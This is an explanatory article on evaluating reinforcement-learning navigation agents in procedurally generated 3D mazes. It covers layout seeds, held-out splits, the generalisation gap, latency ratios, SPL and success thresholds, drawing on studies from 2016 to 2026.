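# Evaluating embodied agents in procedurally generated 3D environments: held-out layouts and success rates

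## Layouts, seeds and success: what these tests measure

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a 3D world from a position inside it and moves through it. To learn whether an agent can find its way around a place it has never seen, researchers test it in virtual mazes, houses or towers that a computer generates in large numbers. A layout is one arrangement of walls, rooms, objects and goals. The agent trains on some layouts, and the researchers then score it on others. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task.

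At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the image from a simulated camera at its position, and chooses an action such as moving forward or turning left. The simulator then advances the world by a moment and returns the next observation. An episode is one attempt, from the start position to success, failure or the time limit. Most of the agents in these experiments were trained by reinforcement learning. The agent begins by acting more or less at random, the simulator returns a numerical reward when something good happens, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In the simplest maze task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), the agent gains 1 point for finding the exit and loses 0.0001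 at every step, with a limit of 2,100 steps. An agent that finds the exit on the last permitted step scores 0.79 and one that needs 100 steps scores 0.99, but both episodes count as successes.

Much of the evidence comes from three platforms. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned the 1993 shooting game Doom into a research tool in which a program receives the screen image and sends back key presses. It renders nearly 7,000 small frames a second on a single processor core, and researchers can load their own maps. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) is a visually richer first-person world built on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Some of its mazes keep the same walls in every episode, while one task generates a new maze each time. In *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), the agent climbs a tower of up to 100 floors, avoiding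 hazards, finding keys and solving puzzles. The generator varies the floor plans, the rooms and the visual style, and the score is the number of floors completed.

Games generated content by algorithm long before these platforms existed. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) describes how the 1984 game Elite fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a stored number whenever the player arrived. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the technique to reduce overfitting rather than to save memory. The Atari games on which they had been testing agents have fixed levels, so an agent can learn a game's particular levels and sequence of events instead of any general skill.

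### Building a maze from a number

Beeching and colleagues generated their VizDoom mazes by depth-first search. The algorithm starts with a grid of cells, each walled off from its neighbours. From the current cell, it picks an unvisited neighbour at random, removes the wall between the two, and moves there. If every neighbour has been visited, it goes back along its path to the most recent cell that still has an unvisited neighbour. It stops when no such cell is left.

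On a 3×3 grid, label the cells A, B, C in the top row, D, E, F in the middle and G, H, I at the bottom. Suppose the search starts at A and the random choices lead to B, E, H, G and D. Cell D is a dead end, since A, E and G have all had visits. The search backs up through G to H, where I is still free, and goes on to I, F and C. The result looks like this:

```
+---+---+---+
| A   B | C |
+---+   +   +
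| D | E | F |
+   +   +   +
| G   H   I |
+---+---+---+
```

The search made eight openings between nine cells, just enough to connect them all, so exactly one route joins any two cells. The route from A to C takes six moves, through B, E, H, I and F. Mazes like this are hard for an agent because every dead end forces it to backtrack all the way before it can try something else, as Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Specialization*.

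Beeching and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which removes 40% of the walls at random. In the small maze, that would mean removing one or two of the four remaining interior walls. If the wall between B and C goes, the maze gains a loop and the shortest path from A to C drops from six moves to two. This change also affects success weighted by path length (SPL), which discounts a success by how far the agent's path exceeded the shortest one. The layout also depends on the algorithm that generates the maze. Depth-first search tends to produce long corridors, while Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms, the common alternatives, produce many short dead ends.

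All the random choices come from a formula that turns one starting number, the layout seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same maze, as long as nobody changes the generator's code or settings. A researcher can therefore specify a test set by listing seeds. Seeds also make it easy to generate many layouts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a 2D platform game in which each of about four billion seeds determines a level.

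Different seeds do not guarantee different layouts. A 3×3 grid has only 192 loop-free mazes that connect every cell, so 256 seeds must produce repeats, and a test maze could easily duplicate a training maze. A 7×7 grid has more than 10^19 such mazes, so accidental repeats hardly matter.

### Dividing the layouts

A careful experiment divides its layouts into three sets. The agent learns on the training set. The developers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the learning rate, and to decide when to stop training. They use the held-out set only for the final score. The validation set is needed because developers who try twenty settings and keep the one with the best held-out score have fitted their design to the held-out layouts, even though the agent never trained on them.

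Jestel and colleagues, who trained a simulated robot to steer through 2D maps, came close to this scheme. They checked each policy on a separate set of seeded maps after every million training steps and measured the final scores on 1,000 maps per generator. Often there are only two groups, training and test. Beeching and colleagues describe 256 training mazes and 64 test mazes, and *NavDoom*, a maze generator for VizDoom, puts 80% of its maps in training files by default and the rest in test files.

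### The generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal picture behind these splits. Write c for a layout, p(c) for the probability that the generator produces it, and R(π, c) for the average score of policy π on that layout. The expected score over the whole distribution is then

R(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c), summed over all layouts c.

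If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, R(π) is the success rate over all the layouts the generator can produce. Nobody can run every layout, so evaluators average the scores from a random sample, and the estimate's precision depends on the sample's size. For an agent whose true success rate is 80%, a test with one episode on each of 64 held-out mazes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

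The generalisation gap compares two such averages:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training layouts) − R(π, held-out layouts).

A toy example shows how the gap between training and held-out success rates can reveal memorisation. Suppose an agent trains on ten mazes, each with six forks between start and exit and two branches at each fork, and the time limit is so tight that one wrong turn means failure. Guessing at every fork would succeed once in 2^6 = 64 attempts on average, or 1.6% of the time. The agent instead learns to recognise each maze by its opening view and replay a stored list of six turns. It succeeds in 100% of attempts on the training mazes, as would an agent that can solve mazes it has never seen. In a new maze, the opening view doesn't help, so the agent replays one of its ten lists anyway, and that list is correct with probability 1/64. Its held-out success rate is therefore 1.6%, the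 same as guessing, and the gap is 98.4 percentage points.

Real agents memorise less neatly, but they still memorise a surprising number of layouts. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and a noticeable gap between training and test performance remained at 16,000. Adding layouts is still an effective remedy. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents on generated levels of the 2D game Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 unseen ones. The win rate of their "runner" agent rose from 9.1% after training on 100 levels to 64.8% after training on 50,000.

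A small gap between training and held-out scores is weaker evidence than a large one. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes running a random policy on the same layouts and reporting its score beside the agent's. He tried this on Procgen, a suite of 2D games with generated levels, using 200 levels for training and 100 others for testing. In the game "heist", the agent at first scored 2.88 on the held-out levels, against 3.15 for random play. Longer training raised its score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but left the held-out score where it was. So the agent had learned something about its 200 training levels, but nothing measurable that carried over to others.

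The gap between training and test scores is also uninformative when the agent trains on a new layout in every episode, as it can in the DeepMind Lab task that generates new mazes. The training and test layouts are then equally new to the agent, so the two scores should agree whether the agent is good or bad. Kirk and colleagues consider such a test worth running as a minimum standard, but it checks for little beyond memorisation.

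### What counts as a success

The definition of success can affect a score as much as the agent's ability. Arimura and colleagues gave their Mario agents ten attempts at each level and counted the level as won if any attempt reached the goal. They state that this measures capability under repeated attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of reaching the goal on each attempt would score about 65% under that rule, but only 10% if it had one attempt per level. To interpret a figure of 64.8%, a reader needs to know which rule produced it.

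Scores also depend, less obviously, on how the tester selects the agent's actions. Many policies output a probability for each action, and the tester can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari compared the two methods on identical agents and levels. In the game "miner", the held-out score was 5.93 with drawn actions and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play earned 1.17. The same trained network therefore scored about five times as high as random play under one method and about half as high under the other. No fixed correction can convert between the two scores, because always taking the most probable action gave the higher score in some of the other games.

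### Same generator or a different one

Another toy agent walks with its left hand on the wall. In a loop-free maze this rule eventually leads through every cell, so with enough time the agent succeeds on all training mazes and all held-out ones. It has memorised nothing and its gap is zero. But removing the wall between B and C in the small maze above leaves the wall between E and F free-standing. An agent that starts in E with its hand on that wall will circle through H, I, F, C and B for ever and never reach a goal in A, D or G.

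The rule worked because of a property that every layout from the first generator shared. A same-generator test, which uses held-out layouts from the same generator and settings as the training layouts, cannot expose that kind of dependence. The 64 test mazes of Beeching and colleagues are such a test, since they came from the same depth-first search and wall removal as the 256 training mazes. A shifted test uses layouts that differ from the training layouts in some chosen respect, such as size, visual theme or generator.

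Jestel and colleagues ran both kinds of test on one policy, which they had trained only on open spaces with scattered obstacles. The policy reached the goal in 99.5% of episodes on 1,000 new maps from the same generator, but in only 3.3% on 1,000 mazes.

Shifted tests need careful interpretation because the new layouts may simply be harder. A policy that Jestel and colleagues trained on mazes from the start succeeded on 75.1% of the test mazes. Roughly a quarter of the 96-point drop could therefore reflect the difficulty of mazes for this kind of robot, and the rest could reflect what the first policy had failed to learn. This comparison requires a specialist trained on the target layouts, which many experiments omit.

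### Layout seeds and training runs

In this literature, "seed" can mean either the number that fixes a layout or the number that fixes the random starting weights of the agent's network, and confusing the two leads to overconfidence. Each new set of starting weights requires a new training run, and two runs of the same method on the same layouts can produce agents of quite different quality. Beeching and colleagues trained three agents for every setting, differing only in their starting weights. Juliani and colleagues likewise separate the seeds that generate towers from those that set an agent's initial weights, and ask for five of each in a test.

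Testing on more layouts gives a more precise score for the agents tested, but little information about how the next training run would turn out. The maze-trained policy of Jestel and colleagues averaged 66.8% over their four generators, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between its three training runs. With 4,000 test maps, the sampling error for each agent is at most 0.8 points. Most of the uncertainty about the method therefore comes from having only three runs, and adding another thousand maps would barely reduce it.

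A single error bar can also combine the two sources of luck. When Cobbe and colleagues measured how CoinRun scores depend on the number of training levels, they drew new training levels for each of five runs, so the spread they report reflects chance in both the levels and the starting weights. When they compared network designs on 500 levels, they used the same levels in every run. The spread in that comparison comes from training alone, and it doesn't show whether the designs would rank in the same order on another 500 levels.

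## From fixed mazes to unseen mazes, 2016–2018

In 2016, researchers usually tested a navigating agent in the maze where it had trained, changing only its starting point or the position of the goal. A high score could reflect memory of that maze rather than general skill at searching mazes. Over the next two years, several groups devised tests to distinguish memory from skill. Some measured how quickly an agent returned to a goal it had already found, and others moved the agent to mazes outside its training set.

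### What the first tasks varied

Kempka and colleagues tested VizDoom on two tasks. In one, the agent stands against a wall of a rectangular room and has to shoot a monster that appears at a random point along the opposite wall. In the other, it starts at a random spot in a maze with an acid floor that steadily drains its health. Medical kits and vials of poison appear in random places, and the agent earns one point for every tick of the game clock it survives, up to 2,100. Standing still earns 284 points, and the trained agent averaged about 1,300. The starting positions and items varied between episodes but the walls did not, although VizDoom didn't require the walls to be fixed.

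In a third VizDoom task, My Way Home, the agent has 2,100 steps to find a piece of armour. In one version, the agent starts each episode from one of 17 locations. As late as 2022, *Image Augmentation Based Momentum Memory Intrinsic Reward for Sparse Reward Visual Scenes* described this version as a test of "scene generalizability", although every episode uses the same map.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly released DeepMind Lab in December 2016. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) wrote in the announcement, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, that agents should adapt automatically to changing circumstances, but few of the thirteen example tasks required much adaptation to new surroundings. According to the technical description by Beattie and colleagues, two fruit-gathering tasks and six navigation tasks had static maps. The goal stayed in one place in three of the navigation tasks and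 moved between episodes in the other three. When the goal moves, the best strategy is to find it once and then return using "long-term knowledge of the maze layout", which the agent acquires over many episodes of training.

Four more tasks were games of laser tag. Two of these gave the opponents random colours and textures in each episode, so that an agent could not learn to recognise them by colour. Only one task, random_maze, randomised the layout of the walls. To do well, an agent would have to explore the new maze, learn its layout and return to the goal as often as possible within each three-minute episode.

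### Timing the return to the goal

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues trained agents in five DeepMind Lab mazes whose walls never changed. The goal was fixed in a small maze of 5×10 cells and a large one of 9×15. Two others had comparable layouts, but their goals moved to a random place at the start of each episode. The fifth was shaped like a capital I, with the goal hidden in one of four arms. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a new random start in the same maze. The goal stayed in place until the episode ended. Episodes lasted 3,600 steps in the small mazes and 10,800 in the large ones, long enough to reach the goal many times.

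Repeated visits make it possible to calculate a latency ratio: the time the agent takes to find the goal first, divided by the average time it takes to find it again. An agent that remembers where the goal was should return faster than it first arrived, which gives a ratio above 1. An agent that searches from scratch every time should have a ratio of about 1. Mirowski and colleagues reported the two times side by side. For one of their strongest designs, a network with memory that also learned to estimate distances from the camera image, they work out as follows:

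| Maze | First find (seconds) | Later finds (seconds) | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Large, fixed goal | 10.9 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Small, moving goal | 14.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Large, moving goal | 15.4 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| I-shaped, moving goal | 8.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A ratio near 1 has different causes in different rows. Where the goal never moves, the agent has learned the goal's position during training and heads straight there, so the first trip takes no longer than the rest. In the large maze with a moving goal, the agent has to search, and finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again. Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the size and difficulty of the maze. The ratio is therefore evidence about memory only when the agent cannot know the goal's position in advance.

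The agent knew the small maze's walls from training, so even the 2.0 there shows only that it could remember a new goal, not that it could learn new walls.

There were also signs that the networks had memorized the mazes. Mirowski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the agent's position from its network's internal activity. In the small maze with a fixed goal, the classifier picked the correct one of 50 locations 64.3% of the time, compared with 2% for a uniform guess, even when the agent had no memory and acted only on the current image. The same kind of agent averaged 83% of a professional game player's score in that maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that it had either stored suitable reactions in its weights or learned to follow walls, and they gave this as a reason for moving the goals.

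Their results also give an early reason for caution about success rates, which ranked two agents in the opposite order from average reward. In the large maze with a moving goal, the best memoryless agent reached the goal at least once in 93 of 100 test episodes and scored 77 points on average. The best agent of the design in the table reached the goal in only 79 episodes but averaged 109 points, because it made more visits in the episodes where it found the goal.

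All these scores came from the mazes used in training. For each maze and design, Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 experiments with randomly chosen settings and averaged the best five, so they also chose the best runs by their scores on the training maze. They did not claim that the results would extend to new mazes. In their conclusion, they predicted that procedurally generated mazes would challenge their best agents because such mazes require more short-term memory than the networks could provide.

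### Early tests on new mazes

Duan, Schulman and colleagues had already run a test of this kind, which they described in the same month in *RL²* (2016). Their VizDoom agents trained on 1,000 randomly generated combinations of maze and target and were tested on 1,000 others. The agent spent two episodes in each maze and kept its memory between them. Training rewarded the total score over both episodes, so the agent had a reason to explore in the first and use what it had learned in the second.

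On small held-out mazes of 5×5 cells, the agent reached the target on 99.3% of first visits. Its average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first visit to 39.1 on the second. Duan and colleagues also tested the agent under a distribution shift, using mazes of 9×9 cells and a time limit four times as long. It still succeeded on 97.1% of first visits, and its average successful path fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. A second visit helped less reliably in the large mazes, where the second path was no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs, so they reflect the method's best performance rather than its usual performance.

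Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, using a network that could look back at particular moments in its past. It took an average of 50.3 steps on its first visit to a small held-out maze and 34.8 on its second. In large mazes, it took 140.5 and 105.9. An agent that moved at random took 188.6 steps on its first visit to a small maze and 187.7 on its second, which confirms that second visits are not easier in themselves.

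In this version of the task, the start and the target stay the same on both visits, so the agent can shorten its second trip by repeating the first without the dead ends. The agents of Mirowski and colleagues, by contrast, had to find their way to the target from an unfamiliar part of the maze after every success.

In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017) gave the agent a map to help it navigate new mazes. They generated 100 training mazes for DeepMind Lab, 20 in each of five sizes from 5×5 to 13×13 cells, and 900 test mazes, 100 in each of nine sizes up to 21×21. The outermost cells are always wall, so the largest test mazes have about three times as much space to move in as the largest training mazes. The agent began on small mazes and moved up a size whenever its recent episodes became short enough.

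| Maze size | Largest training size or below? | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5, 7×7, 9×9 | yes | 100% each |
| 11×11, 13×13 | yes | 99% each |
| 15×15 | no | 98% |
| 17×17, 19×19 | no | 93% each |
| 21×21 | no | 91% |

The agent found more than 90% of the targets even in mazes larger than any it had trained on. With 100 mazes per size, the standard error at 91% is about 3 percentage points, so the decline from 99% is probably real, but the ordering of the three largest sizes could easily be due to chance.

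The agent received an overhead image of the whole maze, with an X on the target but no mark for its own position. A compass gave its approximate heading. During training, but not during testing, the system also had access to the agent's true position. From these inputs the agent learned to match the walls in front of it to part of the map, and so to work out where it was.

Brunner and colleagues used a conventional shortest-path planner, with no trainable parts, to calculate the best direction from every location on the map. The learned part of the system then had to follow that direction. Such a planner works in any grid maze within its range, so some of the agent's success in larger mazes came from the planner rather than from learning. Of the tasks left to the agent, keeping track of its position took the most time. A comparison agent given perfect knowledge of its position and the best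 direction needed far fewer steps, mainly because it did not have to keep turning to look around.

The 91% therefore measures how well an agent can locate itself on a map and follow a planned route. Duan and colleagues also reported success on held-out mazes, but their agents had no map and had to discover the maze by walking through it, so the two figures measure different abilities.

### Five stages from a fixed route to a new maze

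In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues tried to find the point at which an agent like that of Mirowski and colleagues would fail. They complained that most earlier work either trained and tested on the same maps or used unseen maps but measured only how long the agent took to find the goal. One VizDoom experiment they surveyed changed the wall textures for testing but kept the geometry of the training maps. None of these tests could show whether an agent had learned a new layout and then used it.

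They took a simplified version of the Mirowski design, with memory and the extra training signals, and generated 1,100 DeepMind Lab mazes by depth-first search. The first 1,000 were for training and the remaining 100 for testing. An episode lasted 1,200 steps. The goal was worth 10 points and small apples along the way were worth 1 each, while touching a wall cost 0.2. After each visit to the goal the agent went back to a starting point in the same maze. The experiment then randomised the start, the goal and the map in five stages:

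| Stage | Start | Goal | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | fixed | fixed | paths close to the shortest |
| 2 | random | fixed | fixed | paths close to the shortest |
| 3 | fixed | random | fixed | faster returns, but not by the shortest path |
| 4 | random | random | fixed | faster returns, but not by the shortest path |
| 5 | random | random | random | no faster on return, with long detours |

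Random starts changed after every visit to the goal, and random goals changed with every episode. Dhiman and colleagues repeated the first four stages on ten maps, training and testing an agent on each map separately. Mirowski and colleagues had used only two mazes for the fourth stage and found faster returns to the goal in one of them.

Two measures supplied the results in the last column. For the latency ratio, let N be the number of times the agent reaches the goal in an episode, τ₁ the step of its first arrival and τ_N the step of its last. Then

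latency ratio = (N − 1) · τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁).

The other measure, distance inefficiency, covers the same return trips:

distance inefficiency = distance walked after the first find / sum of the shortest distances from each new start to the goal.

A value of 1 means that the agent always took the shortest route back. Unlike SPL, this measure leaves out the initial search, because an agent cannot plan the shortest path to a goal it has not yet found. Both measures exclude episodes in which the agent reaches the goal fewer than two times, so they need to be reported alongside the reward or the number of visits.

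A small calculation shows why reward alone would not have been enough. Suppose agent A forgets the maze after every visit but searches efficiently, and takes 200 steps each time. In 1,200 steps it reaches the goal six times. Agent B searches poorly, and takes 400 steps to find the goal, but remembers the way and returns in 160 steps. It also reaches the goal six times, since 400 + 5 × 160 = 1,200. Both agents earn 60 points from goals, and a success rate would credit both with a success. Their latency ratios are very different:

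A: 5 × 200 / (1,200 − 200) = 1.0

B: 5 × 400 / (1,200 − 400) = 2.5

If both agents walk one cell every ten steps and the shortest routes average ten cells, their distance inefficiencies are 2.0 and 1.6. The reward measures how often an agent arrived, but doesn't distinguish better searching from better memory.

In the main test, on 100 unseen maps, the average reward and the number of visits to the goal rose clearly when Dhiman and colleagues raised the number of training maps from 10 to 100. Going on to 500 and then 1,000 maps brought no significant further gain. The higher reward alone does not show that 100 maps taught the agent to navigate unfamiliar mazes, because the latency ratio and the distance inefficiency gave no sign that it reused anything it had seen of a new map. Agent A would show the same pattern. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that their agent had learned a general way of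 exploring that works tolerably well in the average maze, and that 100 maps offered enough variety to learn it.

They then tested the agent trained on 1,000 maps in two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. In the first, a square circuit, the agent set off in whichever direction it was facing and took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8 points), about the rate expected by chance. The second maze placed the fork away from the start so that the agent's initial heading could not determine its choice. There it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, but the spread of ±35.1 points is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Both routes lead to the goal, so a success rate would not distinguish between them.

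Removing the apples or the random wall textures made no significant difference to the agent's performance on unseen maps. The agent therefore coped with changes in appearance but failed to use the layout.

To compare the fifth-stage agent with the other four stages, Dhiman and colleagues tested it on ten of its 1,000 training maps, and there too the latency ratio was close to 1. The evidence therefore points to a broader failure than the one in the study's abstract, which describes a failure to transfer map use to unseen maps. Training on many maps at once had not produced the skill at all, and the generalisation gap could miss such a fault.

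The negative result also does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. Dhiman and colleagues believed they were the first in this field to combine unseen maps with a measure of map use, but Duan and colleagues had already compared first and second visits to 1,000 unseen mazes in 2016. In the small mazes, their agents' average path was about 1.3 times as long on the first visit as on the second. The figures of Mishra and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.4, so the agents in both studies evidently remembered something. Their networks and training algorithms differed from those in the Dhiman study, and at least in the Mishra study, the second visit could begin from the same start as the first, which is an easier test of memory than a random start. No experiment from this period varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. It is safer to conclude from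 the Dhiman study only that one influential design could use its memory in a maze when it had trained on that maze alone, and stopped doing so when it trained on a thousand.

### Equal training scores, unequal agents

Dhiman and colleagues had shown that agents could earn reward on new mazes without remembering them. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) examined the opposite problem, agents that remember their training mazes too well. Their mazes were 2D grids, and the agent saw the whole grid from above, including its own position, so it had nothing to explore and was not an embodied agent in the sense used here. The simple setting let the researchers tightly control what the agent could memorise.

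Each maze contained two objects worth +1, two worth −1 and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. A perfect episode earned 2.1 points, and an agent that failed to take the key within 200 steps lost a point. Zhang and colleagues used separate layout seeds for training and testing. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes of each kind, which were open rooms, rooms with scattered blocks and rooms with winding tunnels.

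To measure memorisation directly, they also created training mazes in which chance decided whether each object was good or bad. The seed fixed the outcome, so an object that was worth +1 in one maze could be worth −1 in another, but never changed within a maze. No rule could predict the values, and an agent could only score well by learning them maze by maze. The held-out mazes kept the ordinary values, so this kind of learning was useless there. The open rooms gave these average scores:

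| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: held-out | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every agent earned a perfect 2.1 in training, but scores on held-out mazes ranged from below zero to perfect, depending on how many mazes the agent had trained on. With random rewards, the agents still memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, and the network began to run out of capacity only at 10,000. The figures are averages over the three runs with the highest training scores out of 20, so they leave out the runs that failed to learn.

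The design of the network also affected scores on held-out mazes, even when training scores were the same. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and so tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues compared them with fully connected networks, which lack this tendency. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, both kinds scored 2.1 on the training set, but on held-out mazes the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6.

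At the time, many researchers relied on added randomness instead of a separate test set. The idea goes back to Atari games, where a program can reach a high score by replaying a fixed list of button presses without using the screen image. The list stops working if the evaluator changes the starting position or makes the game occasionally repeat the previous action in place of the chosen one ("sticky actions"). Zhang and colleagues tested whether both techniques could prevent overfitting, and then whether they could detect it.

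Random starts, used during training to discourage memorisation, improved held-out scores slightly, but the agents could still fit the open rooms with random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions, which repeat the previous action with 25% probability, gave similar results, both alone and combined with random starts. The combination made memorisation harder in the rooms with scattered blocks but barely changed training scores in the tunnels.

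Adding randomness at test time also failed to detect memorization reliably. Zhang and colleagues took agents trained without added randomness and tested them on their training mazes with random starts, sticky actions or both. Agents that did badly on held-out mazes often kept their high scores in this test. In the recorded paths, when a sticky action pushed an agent one square off course, it stepped back and carried on. This suggests that the agent had memorized something closer to a set of directions for each place than a list of moves, so small disturbances did not throw it off.

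Random starts exposed some of the overfitted agents. In the tunnel mazes, an agent trained on only ten mazes could get lost when it started far from its usual route. But an agent trained on many mazes with random rewards had learned to move around competently from anywhere and had memorised the value of the objects, so changing its starting point did not reveal this overfitting. So the technique's usefulness depends on what the agent has memorised, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

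This matters for the early 3D tasks, in which the starting point was often the main thing that varied. An agent that reaches the goal from all 17 starts in My Way Home isn't replaying one list of moves, but it may still know only that one map. The exact numbers from the 2D grids may not carry over to first-person mazes, where an agent sees only what is in front of it and can easily confuse similar corridors. Still, Mirowski and colleagues' classifier could infer a memoryless agent's position in a familiar maze, which is evidence that first-person agents also store layouts in their weights.

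Zhang and colleagues recommended keeping training and test data apart even when the environment is noisy. Both 3D platforms, DeepMind Lab and VizDoom, came to support this separation. DeepMind Lab's documentation lists a setting called allowHoldOutLevels, which is off by default and unlocks levels marked for testing only. Later training on the platform also relied less on fixed mazes. For *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's multi-task system Gato, researchers trained a DeepMind Lab agent on 18 families of levels that generate a new map for every episode. Beeching and colleagues introduced separate training and test mazes for VizDoom in 2019.

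## Success rate and path length as measures of navigation, 2018–2021

The maze studies of 2016 to 2018 had no common measure of performance. Some reported points, while others reported steps or targets found. A working group of eleven researchers from universities and company laboratories then tried to agree on a standard. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended rules for deciding when an agent has reached its goal, and a single score, success weighted by path length (SPL), which navigation papers still report in 2026. The group wrote its standard tests for scanned and hand-designed buildings, but the rules work equally well for generated mazes.

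### The 2018 recommendations

Anderson and colleagues wanted every study to state how much of the test environment the agent had seen before the episode began. At one extreme they put the fixed-maze experiments of Mirowski and colleagues, in which the agent trained in the test maze for days or weeks. At the other, the agent enters a building it has never seen. Researchers can also give the agent a recording of someone else's walk through the building, or let it explore for a fixed distance, such as 500 metres, before the test. Varying that distance shows how quickly an agent learns a building. The two-visit tests of Duan and colleagues come close to this.

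The agent must also signal that it has finished by taking an extra action, "done" (later papers usually call it "stop"), and the evaluator judges its position at that moment. An agent that never takes this action fails, even if it is standing on the goal when time runs out. Some earlier tests ended the episode as a success as soon as the agent came close enough. Anderson and colleagues objected that an agent could pass such a test by reaching the goal by chance, without recognising it.

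The group measured closeness by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path an agent could walk. A goal half a metre away on the far side of a wall may be ten metres away through the nearest door, so an agent that stops at the wall has not reached it. By default, the agent has to stop within twice its own body width of the goal, or 0.4 metres for the 0.2-metre-wide agent in some of the group's standard tests. If the goal is an area such as a kitchen, the agent's centre has to be inside it.

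These rules give each episode i a verdict Sᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate is the average of the verdicts. SPL also takes account of the route:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ), summed over all N episodes.

Here ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent may stop slightly short of the goal and so walk less than ℓᵢ. The maximum in the denominator keeps the fraction from rising above 1 in that case. Five invented episodes show the calculation:

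| Episode | Success? | Shortest path (m) | Agent's path (m) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | yes | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 | yes | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 4 | yes | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | no | 9 | 14 | 0 |

The agent succeeds in four of five episodes, a success rate of 80%, and its SPL is 2.8/5 = 0.56. Another agent could also score 0.56 by succeeding in only 56% of episodes but taking the shortest path in each success, so SPL should be reported with the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives 0.70, the average path ratio of the four successes.

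In most unfamiliar buildings, an agent cannot achieve an SPL of 1, because the evaluator computes the shortest path from a complete map and the agent has to search. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex new environments and suggested testing people on each dataset to calibrate it. For *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), five robotics researchers steered through scanned homes in search of objects, with the same camera views as the agents. They succeeded in 98% of episodes, but their SPL was only 0.533. The study's best agent had an SPL of 0.482, close to the human score, but its success rate of 84.4% was well below theirs.

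### How close is close enough?

Researchers have used success thresholds from 10 centimetres to 3 metres. The 3-metre threshold comes from Room-to-Room, a task in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings, jumping from one camera position to the next. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced the task, justifies the threshold as a margin of about one camera position. It is also below the shortest starting distance of 5 metres, so an agent can't succeed by stopping immediately.

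The effect of the threshold is easy to see in *Bridging the Indoor-Outdoor Gap* (2026), where an agent starts in the street near a shop and has to reach the entrance. The researchers retrained three earlier systems on their own data and scored all four at three thresholds:

| Agent | Within 0.1 m | Within 0.2 m | Within 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeNav (the new system) | 33.8% | 70.1% | 89.6% |
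| OmniNav | 18.8% | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| CityWalker | 13.8% | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| NoMaD | 4.1% | 15.1% | 29.2% |

Adding 20 centimetres of tolerance raised BridgeNav's success rate from a third of episodes to nearly nine in ten. The four agents stayed in the same order, but BridgeNav's lead over OmniNav varied. Its success rate was 80% higher than OmniNav's at the strictest threshold and 24% higher at the loosest. In percentage points, the lead was widest at an intermediate threshold, at 23. Anderson and colleagues had suggested reporting SPL over a range of thresholds, which would show such differences.

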